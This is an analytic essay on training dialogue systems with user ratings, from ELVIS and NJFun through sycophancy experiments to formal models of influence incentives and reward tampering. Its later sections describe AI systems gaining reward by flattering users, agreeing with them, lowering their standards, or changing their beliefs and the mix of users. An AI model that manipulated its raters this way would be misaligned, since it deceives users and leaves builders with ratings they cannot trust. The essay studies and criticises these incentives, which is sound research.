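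ELVIS chose an initiative style near the start of each call and kept to it, so for initiative this procedure does little more than compare the average scores of two groups of calls. Walker accepted that a conventional experiment could perhaps have compared strategies on this scale, but the purpose was to find out whether the method worked at all.

The best strategy was system initiative. For reading, the best option was to start with the first matching message. For summaries, it was to give both sender and subject early in the call and use the shorter, context-dependent summary later. Outside an experiment, ELVIS could not detect how far a caller had got, so Walker tested a version that used the shorter summary throughout. Six new users each made three calls to it.

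| Average per call | Training, system initiative | Training, mixed initiative | All training calls | Test of learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| User believed the task was complete | 87% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| User turns | 21.5 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 28.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 31.7 |

Training calls with system initiative lasted 339 seconds on average, compared with 296 for mixed initiative. The extra time did not lower the final reward, which has no term for length. Walker, Fromer and colleagues (1998) had already found in *What Can I Say?* that users preferred the system-initiative version even though the mixed-initiative one was quicker, and suggested that system initiative was easier to learn and more predictable.

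Objective task success hardly differed between the two styles. In the first 108 calls, Walker, Fromer and Narayanan measured a κ of 0.81 for system initiative and 0.83 for mixed initiative. Walker later remarked that if task completion had been the reward, the method would have found no difference between the strategies, because users could complete the tasks with any of them. Directive prompts therefore had an advantage under user ratings that they would not have had under task success.

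The 3.9-point gap in satisfaction may be somewhat inflated. Fromer reports that 18 people used each initiative style in the first experiment, while all 31 people in the next used system initiative, after a tutorial call that guided them through a typical task. The averages in the table imply that about two-thirds of Walker's training calls used system initiative, so those calls probably include many from people who had taken the tutorial. The first experiment is a fairer comparison, and its gap was 2.9 points (26.6 against 23.7), with the same recognition scores as in the table.

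Singh, Kearns and colleagues (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used the survey answers themselves as the reward, without a fitted equation. They also found that system initiative had the higher value, both in ELVIS and in TOOT, the train timetable system. The ELVIS result comes from largely the same calls, so only TOOT adds much new evidence. Shorter calls were better in TOOT, while in ELVIS there seemed to be a best length for each stage of the task, which may help to explain why ELVIS users put up with the extra questions.

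### Did the program discover speech shaping?

In training, callers who heard narrow questions had much better recognition scores, recognition had the largest weight in the reward, and ELVIS learned to choose the narrow questions. But its designers had already worked out most of this strategy of improving ratings by changing how people talk. Walker explains that earlier researchers recommended system initiative because it guides users into saying things the system is more likely to understand. ELVIS only had to choose between two styles that people had written, one of which was included to guide users in this way.

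The program also could not represent its effect on callers. None of its 18 states recorded which words a caller used or how many. It could detect that calls with one prompt style scored higher than calls with the other, but not that the difference had anything to do with how callers spoke.

Part of the difference in recognition came from the recogniser's smaller vocabulary. When ELVIS asked "Which sender?", the recogniser accepted only answers to that question. Even a caller who would have said "Kim" anyway was easier to recognise, because there were fewer other words to confuse "Kim" with. The question and the recogniser's vocabulary changed together in the experiment, so we can't tell how much of the gain from .72 to .88 came from each. Only the part that came from callers changing what they said belongs to the input path.

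Directive prompts also help people who don't know what to say. Callers using mixed initiative left ELVIS waiting for a reply 4.2 times per call, compared with 2.7 times for system initiative, and they asked for help more often. Fromer attributed the success of system initiative to users' inexperience as well as better recognition, and expected that experienced users might come to prefer mixed initiative. Walker also noted that all the callers were novices and that their preferences might change with practice. A prompt like "Say Read, Summarize, or say Help" teaches callers the commands as well as restricting what they say, and users could reasonably rate it higher just for the instruction.

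The program mostly did not favour the other options that constrained users, which suggests it had not learned a general lesson about constraining them. In the values that Walker, Fromer and Narayanan calculated for callers who had finished one of their two tasks, the reading option that told callers exactly what to say scored 0.07, while the one that simply started reading scored 0.21. Asking callers to choose the type of summary scored −0.03, the lowest of the three summary options, although that value was still changing when the data ran out.

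Fromer's results complicate this a little. When Fromer rewarded the program in every state as well as at the end of the call, again with recognition weighted most heavily, telling callers what to say was the best option once they had finished at least one task. Rewarding recognition at every step may therefore create a stronger incentive to script users than giving a single score at the end. But the values for reading options varied a lot between Fromer's analyses, so this is a weak result.

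The test on new users is the weakest evidence that shaping raised the ratings. Satisfaction was significantly higher than in training (p = .047), but recognition was not. Its score of .81 was about the same as for all the training calls together and lower than for those with system initiative. Rejections were no more frequent than in training, and interruptions, which count against a call, rose from 3.7 to 7.8. Of the four terms in the reward, only the users' belief that they had finished the task clearly improved. Ratings were therefore higher under the learned policy, but not because of the term that had carried the most weight in choosing it.

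The test had only six users, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They may have been more patient than the training group, or their speech may have been harder to recognise. Walker also compared them with the whole training group, whose average was easy to beat because a third of its calls used the losing style. The experiment shows that a program can use ratings to select a prompt that shapes speech, but not that the shaping was why users were happier.

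### NJFun and a reward for getting the task right

Two years later, a team that included Walker published an experiment with a different kind of reward. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, built NJFun, a telephone service that helped people find things to do in New Jersey. It needed the type of activity, the town and the time of day. The system had two options in each of 42 states, which gives about 4.4 trillion policies. Some of these choices concerned whether to confirm the recogniser's output, and the others concerned initiative.

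NJFun's designers varied the wording of a prompt separately from what the recogniser would accept in reply, whereas ELVIS had changed the two together. A prompt could be open ("How may I help you?") or directive ("Please tell me the location that you are interested in"). They called an open prompt user initiative. They called a directive prompt system initiative if the recogniser accepted only the requested item, and mixed initiative if it also accepted other details.

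The reward was +1 if NJFun searched its database for exactly the activity, town and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 if it got anything wrong. Users' opinions didn't affect the reward, so the judgement path is closed and NJFun can't gain just by pleasing callers. The input path stays open because NJFun has to recognise the caller's words to run the right search, so it can still gain by getting callers to say something easier to recognise.

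In training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls to a version of NJFun that chose between its options at random. The learned policy began with the open question, "How may I help you?" If that failed to get the activity, NJFun listed the activities and asked the caller to name one. If NJFun failed to get the town, it generally asked for the town directly but still accepted other details. It mostly confirmed answers when recognition confidence was low. NJFun therefore used narrow questions as a fallback, whereas ELVIS used them from the start.

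The change of reward may not explain this difference. NJFun also had a different recogniser and a different task, and unlike ELVIS, it could change its style from one question to the next. An open question does little harm if a narrower one can follow whenever it fails. To isolate the effect of the reward, someone would have to train the same system once on ratings and once on task success. Singh, Kearns and colleagues had come close to this with TOOT, though both rewards they compared were users' judgements. They replaced users' willingness to use the system again with users' belief that they had completed the task, and most of their results stayed the same.

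When 21 new users tried the learned policy in 124 calls, the completion rate was 64%, up from 52% in training. The increase was just short of statistical significance (p = .059), but two related measures that gave partial credit improved significantly. None of the five survey measures changed significantly, and users' stated willingness to use NJFun regularly fell slightly, from 2.87 to 2.72 out of 5. Fewer people gave very high or very low ratings than in training, which Singh and colleagues could not explain.

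The gain came entirely from callers' later calls. Completion rose from 46% to 69% in their last four calls and fell from 66% to 55% in their first two, although this drop was not significant. The pattern fits Fromer's expectation that open prompts would suit experienced callers better. It also means the right policy depends on the caller's experience, while a single learned policy averages over all callers.

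Singh and colleagues also estimated how NJFun would have done with several standard policies, using the training calls that happened to follow each one. Always using system initiative gave an average reward of −0.08 without confirmation and −0.60 with it. Always using open prompts and confirming the answers gave 0.27, and the learned policy gave 0.67. But the program had chosen the learned policy because it did well on those same training calls. With new users its average was 0.274, almost exactly the estimate for open prompts with confirmation. Each estimate is based on only 5 to 15 calls, too few to determine whether learning beat a sensible fixed design.

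The designers limited both programs' options for practical reasons. A system that tries options at random on real callers will eventually use every combination, and Singh and colleagues stress how carefully they had to write the prompts so that each one would make sense. They fixed the obvious choices in advance, so NJFun could never open a call by saying goodbye. ELVIS could not compliment the caller, ask for a good rating or announce that it had found the right message when it hadn't. Some of these actions might have raised Comp, and with it the reward. We can't know from the experiments whether the programs would have learned to use them, because nobody had written them as options.

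## How ratings rise when the service does not improve

ELVIS earned reward whenever callers believed they had finished a task, whether or not they had. A study of programmers suggests how wrong such beliefs can be. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues hired 49 programmers to question GitHub Copilot, an assistant built on language models, about the code of iTrust, a medical records program. The programmers had to determine whether the code met 148 requirements drawn from HIPAA, the US law that protects health information.

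Copilot's answers covered how far the code met a requirement, why, and which files and lines were involved. The programmers rated their agreement with each part on a four-point scale, where 3 meant "agree". Two experts had separately worked out their own answers and then resolved the differences between them.

| Part of the answer | Programmers' mean agreement (out of 4) | Match with the experts (0 to 1) |
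| --- | --- | --- |
| How far the code meets the requirement | 3.27 | 0.381 |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | 0.520 |
| Place in the code | 3.34 | 0.203 |

The programmers agreed with 91% to 94% of the answers, and agreed most with the least accurate part. One participant strongly agreed when Copilot cited a file that handles resetting passwords, although the requirement concerned procedures for creating them.

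The two columns use different scales, so the gap between them can't be measured exactly. The first and last accuracy figures are F1 scores, which combine how much of an answer was right with how much of the right answer it contained. The middle one measures how similar two texts are in meaning, so 0.520 doesn't mean that half the reasoning was correct. The score for code location is also odd, because it should lie between 0.142 and 0.151 but is higher than both, though all three are low. Some of the mismatch may also reflect differences of opinion. The experts chose between four levels, including "satisfied" and "weakly satisfied", and a programmer who accepted one of these where the experts chose the other wasn't badly misled.

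The programmers also mostly agreed with one another, and their ratings diverged noticeably on only 13 to 19 of the 148 requirements, depending on the part of the answer. Averaging over more raters removes individual slips, but not a mistake that most raters share.

### A satisfaction equation without task success

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues then applied PARADISE to the conversations, of which 34 remained after they discarded 15 low-quality responses. They started with 21 candidate predictors of satisfaction and removed the least significant one at a time until only significant ones were left:

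Satisfaction = −0.583·N(words per response) − 0.485·N(given data) + 0.422·N(proactive turns)

"Given data" counts the turns that supplied information, and a proactive turn is one where Copilot took the initiative. Task success was the last predictor removed (p = .134).

The researchers attached a warning to the equation: "Do not optimize an agent against this function." They expect that doing so would make the system's wrong answers more convincing without making them less common. The equation clearly supports part of this, since none of its terms rewards accuracy. An agent trained on it would learn to be brief and forthcoming. It is reasonable to guess that brevity also makes errors more convincing, but the study didn't test this.

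The equation is fragile. The regression used 32 conversations and, with nearly all the predictors included, explained 73% of the variance in ratings. With that few ratings, 21 predictors made of random numbers would explain about two-thirds of the variance on average. The significance levels of the three selected predictors were also not adjusted for the selection process. "Given data" is close to a measure of conversation length, because it applied to 370 of the 406 turns and had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of turns. One conversation supplied 12 of the 36 proactive turns, so a single user may have strongly influenced the weight on proactive turns.

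Success may still have affected satisfaction, since an effect of the same size would probably have been significant in twice as many conversations. The measure of success is also puzzling, because its values reach 1.80, while the κ of the original method can't exceed 1. The low accuracy of answers that programmers endorsed is much firmer evidence than the absence of success from the equation.

The programmer who accepted the password file was misinformed about the result. If a colleague pointed out the mistake, the rating would presumably fall. But a rating can also rise because a person's standards or mood have changed, even when they know what they received and there is no mistake to point out. The study of programmers mainly shows misinformed raters. It doesn't show what misled them, because the researchers did not vary Copilot's behaviour. To find causes, we need experiments that change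 one thing and compare the ratings.

### Expectations

In an experiment by Raita and Oulasvirta, 36 people tested an unfamiliar mobile device. Before the test, some read a favourable review, some read an unfavourable one, and the rest read nothing. Half of the participants were given easy tasks and half were given hard ones. Those who had read the favourable review rated the device higher afterwards than either other group, even when their tasks were hard and they failed most of them. People forgive usability problems in a device they expected to be good, according to *People more likely to enjoy new phone if expectations favorable, study finds* (2010), a news release about the research.

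People who fail most of their tasks usually notice, so their ratings seem to reflect leniency more than ignorance. They may have blamed themselves or decided to give the device another chance. Only about six people were in each combination of review and difficulty, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The favourable review worked by raising expectations, whereas the railway line's warning earlier was supposed to work by lowering them. Both can happen, according to *An exploration of the relation between expectations and user experience*, which reports two online experiments. Participants read a review of a simple game that either primed their expectations or was neutral, then played and rated it. They tended to move their ratings towards what they expected when the game matched it, and away from it when the game's quality didn't fit. Praising a product in advance therefore helps only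 if the product is good enough for people to believe the praise afterwards, and a clearly bad system might do better with a modest introduction.

People's standards can also change while their beliefs about the product stay the same. Dimofte and Johansson (2009), in *Scale-dependent automatic shifts in brand evaluation standards*, found that consumers could rate one brand as objectively worse than another on a numerical scale and still judge it to be as good or better on a verbal one. They explain that people apply different standards to brands when they expect different things from them. Similarly, a caller might correctly report that a railway's phone line asked five questions and an airline's only two, yet call the railway's line "good" because railway lines are usually worse. User satisfaction questionnaires mostly use verbal scales. Measures such as the number of turns would not change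 with the caller's standards.

These effects may not last. *The role of expectations in service evaluation* followed 165 people who had started using a mobile payment service. Their expectations influenced how usable and enjoyable they found it after three weeks, but by six weeks their accumulated experience had the strongest influence on what they intended to do. A dialogue system that asks for a rating right after the first call gives users little chance to revise their first impressions, so expectations probably matter most then.

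### Flattery

A dialogue system can easily compliment its users, though it has little control over the reviews they read. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a cooperative task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattery group knew that the praise had nothing to do with their performance. They still felt better, rated the interaction more highly and thought better of the computer than the people who received neutral feedback. They responded similarly to the people who received sincere praise.

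This experiment is the clearest evidence that a rating can rise through mood, because the participants knew where the compliments came from. They also reported that they had performed better, so mood may not be the only cause. People apparently believe praise a little even when they know it is empty. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

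A system can also win sympathy after it has failed. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, by Nass and Yen, describes a new version of Clippy, the unpopular paper-clip assistant in Microsoft's office software. This version blamed a scapegoat, a tactic Nass had found in research on how unpopular people make friends. After each suggestion, Clippy asked whether it had been helpful. If the user clicked "no", Clippy said that this made it angry and proposed complaining to Microsoft. It tried to improve the user's opinion in the same exchange in which it asked for a rating, while the suggestion remained as useless as before.

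### Politeness

People may also give a rating that is kinder than their opinion. A teacher who asks students in person how the lesson went will hear kinder answers than a stranger who asks on the teacher's behalf. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether the same applies to machines in *Are People Polite to Computers?* They ran two studies of 30 people each, one with a text-based computer and one with a voice-based computer. After a task, participants evaluated the computer on the same machine, on an identical one, or on paper. In both studies, their answers were more positive and more uniform when the computer asked about itself.

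Unlike flattery and expectations, politeness can raise a rating without changing the rater's private opinion of the service. The rater reports a better opinion than they hold.

But the effect did not appear when Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with many more people in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. The study followed the original scripts with 132 participants, mostly in their early twenties. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, then gave a 12-question test. It told all participants that they had answered the same eight questions correctly, and it praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer on 21 adjectives, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room.

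In the original, with ten people in each group, those who answered on the same machine gave an average rating of 5.6, and those who answered on the other gave 4.5. In the replication, the average was 5.7 on both. Heyselaar suggests that people treat computers socially only while the technology is new to them. The original participants used computers every day, but mainly for word processing and email, so a computer that commented on their answers must have been new to them.

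Heyselaar also raises another possibility. People now assume that computers are connected, so participants may have thought that the first machine would see their answers anyway and been polite in both rooms. The averages fit this explanation, since both are close to the original "polite" score and well above the other original score. But the participants were from a different country and generation, and their ratings might have been higher for many reasons. Testing the explanation would require a condition in which people were sure that the first machine could not learn what they had written.

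Other results also point to a weaker effect. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested a version of the idea with robots, and their data did not support it. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please or defer to an interviewer they believed was human than to a computer. But a chatbot that writes fluent English is very different from a 1990s desktop computer. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* makes this point and predicts that people will treat language models socially, but does not show that they do. Politeness could plausibly inflate chatbot ratings, but this has not yet been measured well.

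A friendly tone has had modest effects too. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated an earlier study of chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style again made the chatbot seem more socially present, but the earlier results replicated only in part, and the effects were generally smaller.

### Agreement

What a chatbot tells users about themselves seems to matter more than the warmth of its tone. The evidence comes from experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

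In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the person to be in the wrong, but the language model GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read either a reply that supported them or one that shared the forum's view. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The sycophantic version of the model took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do.

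| Effect of the supportive reply, compared with the critical one | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, supposed author varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply (points on a 7-point scale) | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

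The supportive replies also increased trust. In the live chats and the first experiment, people were about 13% more willing to return with similar questions. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reported two of the experiments. The published version adds the one that varied the supposed author, which had results in the same direction.

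The added experiment also tests the judgement path in isolation. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that it came from an AI system. The texts were identical, and an AI system had written all of them. Participants who believed a person had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher and were more willing to return. Since the service was the same, the whole increase came from what participants believed about its source. The label made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their view of the dispute.

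In the experiment that varied tone, a warm, informal style had no significant effect of its own on quality ratings, trust or willingness to return. A sycophantic model made to sound more neutral would therefore probably keep most of its advantage in ratings.

It is harder to say whether people preferred agreement because they were misinformed or because it put them in a better mood, since the experiments don't separate the two. Cheng and colleagues point out that people enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed, which would raise ratings through mood. But participants also became more convinced that they were right, and people who believe they are right will think a reply that agrees with them is accurate. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so readers had less reason to question the flattering version. Participants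 often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many of them were misinformed about the kind of advice they were getting, though they probably enjoyed it as well.

The programmers could in principle have found the mistake by opening the right file. Someone asking for advice about a quarrel has no similar record to check the advice against, and the advice itself changes the view of the quarrel that the person will use to judge it.

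Every reply in the comparison either supported the user or criticised them. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because readers tended to interpret replies meant to be neutral as supportive. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from people rewarding agreement and how much from punishing criticism. A system would gain from the difference either way, but it might only need to avoid disagreeing with users, without praising them.

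The imagined disputes also allow a firmer conclusion than the live chats, because the forum's verdict gives some reason to think that the supportive reply was the worse advice. Reddit users' judgment is not authoritative, however. The live chats were about real conflicts with no outside verdict, and some of the participants may well have been right. Participants also rated a model after a single conversation, so the experiments don't show whether the preference would last after a few weeks of following its advice.

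### Is a pleased user a well-served one?

A designer could object that much of this is good service. People use systems partly for the experience, and a caller who feels respected has received something of value. The field's definitions support this objection. *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021) treats usability as something that emerges from the interaction of users, products, tasks and environments, which no instrument can measure directly. Assessing it involves both subjective and objective measures. On this view, there is no "real" quality underneath the rating that flattery could hide.

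Much of the objection is right. The people in Fogg and Nass's experiment enjoyed the session more even though they knew the compliments were empty, and it is hard to say what they lost. There is also little wrong with reassuring a nervous caller. If two systems give the same correct train times, the more pleasant one is better.

The caller's pleasure is a real benefit, but builders also use ratings as evidence when they decide which version of a system to keep, and they usually want to know whether the information was right. Because a rating is a single number, the caller's pleasure makes it a poorer guide to everything else.

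The objection is weakest when the person giving the rating was misinformed. The programmer who strongly agreed with the password answer wanted to know about passwords, not just to feel well informed. If that answer had been used in a real compliance review, it would have put patients at risk. The quarrels also affected other people, who could not rate the replies. When participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received supportive ones.

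Users may also rate a service before they discover its mistakes. A caller who is given the wrong train time may hang up satisfied, fill in the questionnaire, and find out hours later on the platform.

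## Why a system trained on ratings can gain by changing the rater

Most of the effects described so far came from experimenters, who wrote the compliments, handed out the reviews or chose which side a chatbot took. A learning system has no such plan, and its training only pushes it toward higher reward. To work out when changing the rater increases that reward, we need a model in which the rater can change.

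The equation behind ELVIS isn't such a model, because it treats the caller's judgement as a fixed yardstick. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the yardstick with a person whose judgement can shift. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- s is the state of the world outside the person. In a dialogue system, this includes what the caller has said and what the system has understood.
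- θ (theta) is the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- a is the system's action.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action leads to a new state of the world s′ and a new cognitive state θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

The same call can therefore earn 3 points from a caller in one frame of mind and 5 from the same caller in another.

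Speech shaping mainly changes s, while influence on the caller's judgement changes θ. The distinction isn't sharp, because a caller's vocabulary is also part of their mental state. One way to draw it is to imagine playing the caller a recording of an old call. A caller who has only learned to say "retrieve" would give the recording the same rating as before, but one whose standards have dropped would rate it higher. Speech shaping can also change θ, for example if callers who have mastered the commands start to expect more. Carroll and colleagues leave it to the modeller to decide what counts as part of θ.

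### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob's reward for each action depends on which state he is in when the system acts:

| Bob's state | Reward for doing nothing | Reward for showing conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
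| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step as it happens and the system maximises the total, which Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward. The result depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up its reward.

| Horizon | Total if the system never shows them | Total if it always shows them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
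| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influencing the user loses 100 reward at the first step and gains 100 at every later step, so it increases total reward over any horizon longer than two steps. The system therefore has an influence incentive, meaning that it gets more reward by changing the user than by leaving them as they were. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning maximise something close to real-time reward, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment.

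Adding up Bob's scores assumes that a point from natural Bob is worth the same as a point from converted Bob. So even if the numbers are right, a higher total doesn't by itself show that he is better off as a conspiracy theorist. If natural Bob knew about the rule, he could raise his penalty until influencing him no longer increased the total. Converted Bob could then raise his reward, and neither would have a reason to stop.

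In another of their examples, a person gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Once influenced, the same person gives 25 and 20, so they prefer being left alone by 5 points in both states. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15 points, while influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by making the person rate more generously, even though the person would rather not be influenced.

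### Whose opinion counts

Scoring everything by Bob's original opinions stops the system from manipulating him if he starts in his natural state, because showing him conspiracy theories then lowers the score by 100 at every step. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn what he likes, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. Even if he drifted back to his natural state, the system would convert him again. Asking him about his preferences from time to time may not help, because while he is kept a conspiracy theorist he will say he wants to stay one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

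A reward fitted once to novices' ratings might have a similar effect in a dialogue system. Walker's callers were all novices, and ELVIS learned from their ratings to prefer narrow prompts. Callers who hear only narrow prompts get little practice with open ones, so the same preference could appear in a later survey. Each caller made only three calls, so this could not have shown up in the experiment.

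Scoring by initial opinions can also push people away from those opinions. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system scored by his initial ambition encourages him to write, and keeps doing so after he becomes miserable.

A caller who fills in a questionnaire at the end of a call judges the whole conversation in the frame of mind it has produced, so the final θ scores every step. For Bob, this removes the initial penalty for influence. He would have given −100 before being influenced, but he fills in the form afterwards and gives every step 100 points. Without influence he would give each step 10, so influence gives a higher total even at a horizon of one.

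Carroll and colleagues put users' end-of-conversation ratings of chatbots in this category. They suggest that the usual way of training language models, on people's comparisons of replies, is similar because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. ELVIS users also answered their questionnaires at the end of the call.

If the state includes θ, one fixed formula can give the reward for every combination of s and θ. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible if the state also records the whole history. But whoever writes the formula must still decide first whose opinion counts.

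### An invented example from the telephone

Suppose a caller rates a bus information line 4 out of 6 after every call. During the first call, the line could teach the caller phrases its speech recogniser handles well. The lesson is tedious, so the first rating drops to 3, but later calls go more smoothly and get a 4.5.

The line could instead spend that time describing how badly other telephone services work. This is equally tedious, so the first rating again drops to 3. From then on, the caller expects less and gives 4.5 for the same service as before.

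| Calls | Total rating if the line does neither | Total rating with either tactic | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.5 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 43.5 | +3.5 |

Both tactics produce a net gain once the horizon is longer than three calls. In general, a tactic that loses c in the first call and gains g in each later one produces a net gain when the number of calls exceeds 1 + c/g. For Bob, c is 110 and g is 90, so the threshold is about 2.2 calls.

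The two tactics produce exactly the same ratings, so a program that learns from ratings alone would not prefer the lesson. If the talk about other services were shorter and lowered the rating by only half a point, it would be worthwhile after two calls instead of three, and the program would choose it. The recogniser's logs would show the difference between the tactics, because accuracy improves only after the lesson. A reward that includes recognition, like the one Walker fitted, would therefore favour the lesson.

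The example assumes that both effects last. If the extra half point halved with every call, the later gains would be 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, whose total never reaches the one point lost at the start. There is little evidence on how long real effects last, but a useful skill may well outlast a lowered standard, which would give the lesson an advantage over a long horizon.

### Short and long horizons

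Researchers have disagreed about whether it is safest to train a system on one step at a time. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon, which is the number of steps ahead the system is trained to optimize.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes five conversations to win someone over, a system that trains on single conversations can't carry out the whole plan during training. A longer horizon also gives later gains more time to make up for the reward lost at first, as it does for Bob and for the bus line. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases where one action changes the person permanently. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, maximising real-time reward will lead to influence once the horizon is long enough. The size of the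 initial loss only affects how long the horizon must be.

The third effect works in the other direction, because a longer horizon can lead a system to account for later harms. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the site less later. A system that considers only the next step will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But in their clickbait example, the best policy over a longer fixed period is to show real news until the last step and then clickbait, because there is no later reward to lose.

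The railway caller who finds out on the platform that the train time was wrong is in a similar position. If the system's reward is settled at the questionnaire, the discovery doesn't affect it. If the reward also depends on later calls, the caller's anger may lower it, but only if the caller rings again.

Lengthening the horizon can also replace one problem with another. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender system that stops using clickbait when its horizon grows, but can then learn to make users addicted.

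Users, like systems, have planning horizons. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models people who decide deliberately whether to engage with a recommendation but have less control over how long they stay. It examines how far ahead such users must look to align the algorithm with their own interests. Someone who cares mostly about the present has little reason to turn down a tempting item today for better recommendations next month. Similarly, a caller who gives an honest low rating helps improve later calls but gets little immediate benefit.

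### When a short horizon turns out to be long

Developers may also be wrong about how far ahead their system optimizes. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. It chose one video at a time, but the watch time it predicted depended on everything that happened later in the session. If developers keep retraining such a predictor on the results of its own choices, it moves towards the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session. The proof of this assumes accurate predictions, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real systems are messier.

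Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found another way a system can unintentionally be given a long horizon. They tested learners on a small game in which a player repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point now but adds one point on the next turn. Like the bus line's lesson, it trades an immediate loss for a later gain.

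Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only the current turn's reward, so they should always have defected, and simple learning algorithms almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each learner was still adjusting itself to the current turn's reward, but those that happened to have cooperated earlier were now scoring well, so the selection step copied them.

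Q-learning, the method Walker used, sometimes failed even without this selection step. In three of five runs, a learner that was supposed to ignore future rewards kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last action, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the bonus for having cooperated the turn before, and Q-learning credited the bonus to the current action.

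A company could create the same kind of selection by hand. Suppose it trains several versions of a phone line on the ratings of single calls, runs each for six months with its own callers, and keeps the version with the best average. A version that happened to lower its callers' standards in the first month would have an advantage by the sixth, even though no version was trained to change its callers to get better ratings later.

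### Changing who gives the ratings

A system can also gain by changing which users it has, even if each remaining user stays the same. Krueger and colleagues consider a news recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can score better by making better predictions, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. The audience may change because users' interests shift or because some users leave. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in an algorithm's incoming data caused by its own behaviour.

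In one simulation, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the simulated audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so it can't show how easily real readers change. It does show that the training method affected the size of the shift even though the performance measure stayed the same. At equal accuracy, the selected learners also caused more shift, but only above 60% accuracy, apparently because weaker learners weren't good enough to benefit.

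A satisfaction score gives a system a similar opportunity. Xiu and colleagues treated the departure of dissatisfied users as a measurement error, but it would also reward a learning system that maximised the average rating, because the users who remained would be more satisfied. A system that maximised the total would instead lose points whenever an unhappy caller stopped calling.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from individuals to society. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, differences between people, and the social networks that connect them. If people influence one another, a system could change the opinions of raters it has never spoken to.

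### Gaming, tampering and the designer's assumptions

If a system lowers its callers' standards to get better ratings, it has interfered with the measurement. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines this idea precisely by distinguishing the reward an agent receives from the reward its designers intended. Reward tampering occurs when an agent raises the received reward by inappropriately influencing the process that produces it. In one form, feedback tampering, the agent influences the feedback from which its reward function learns.

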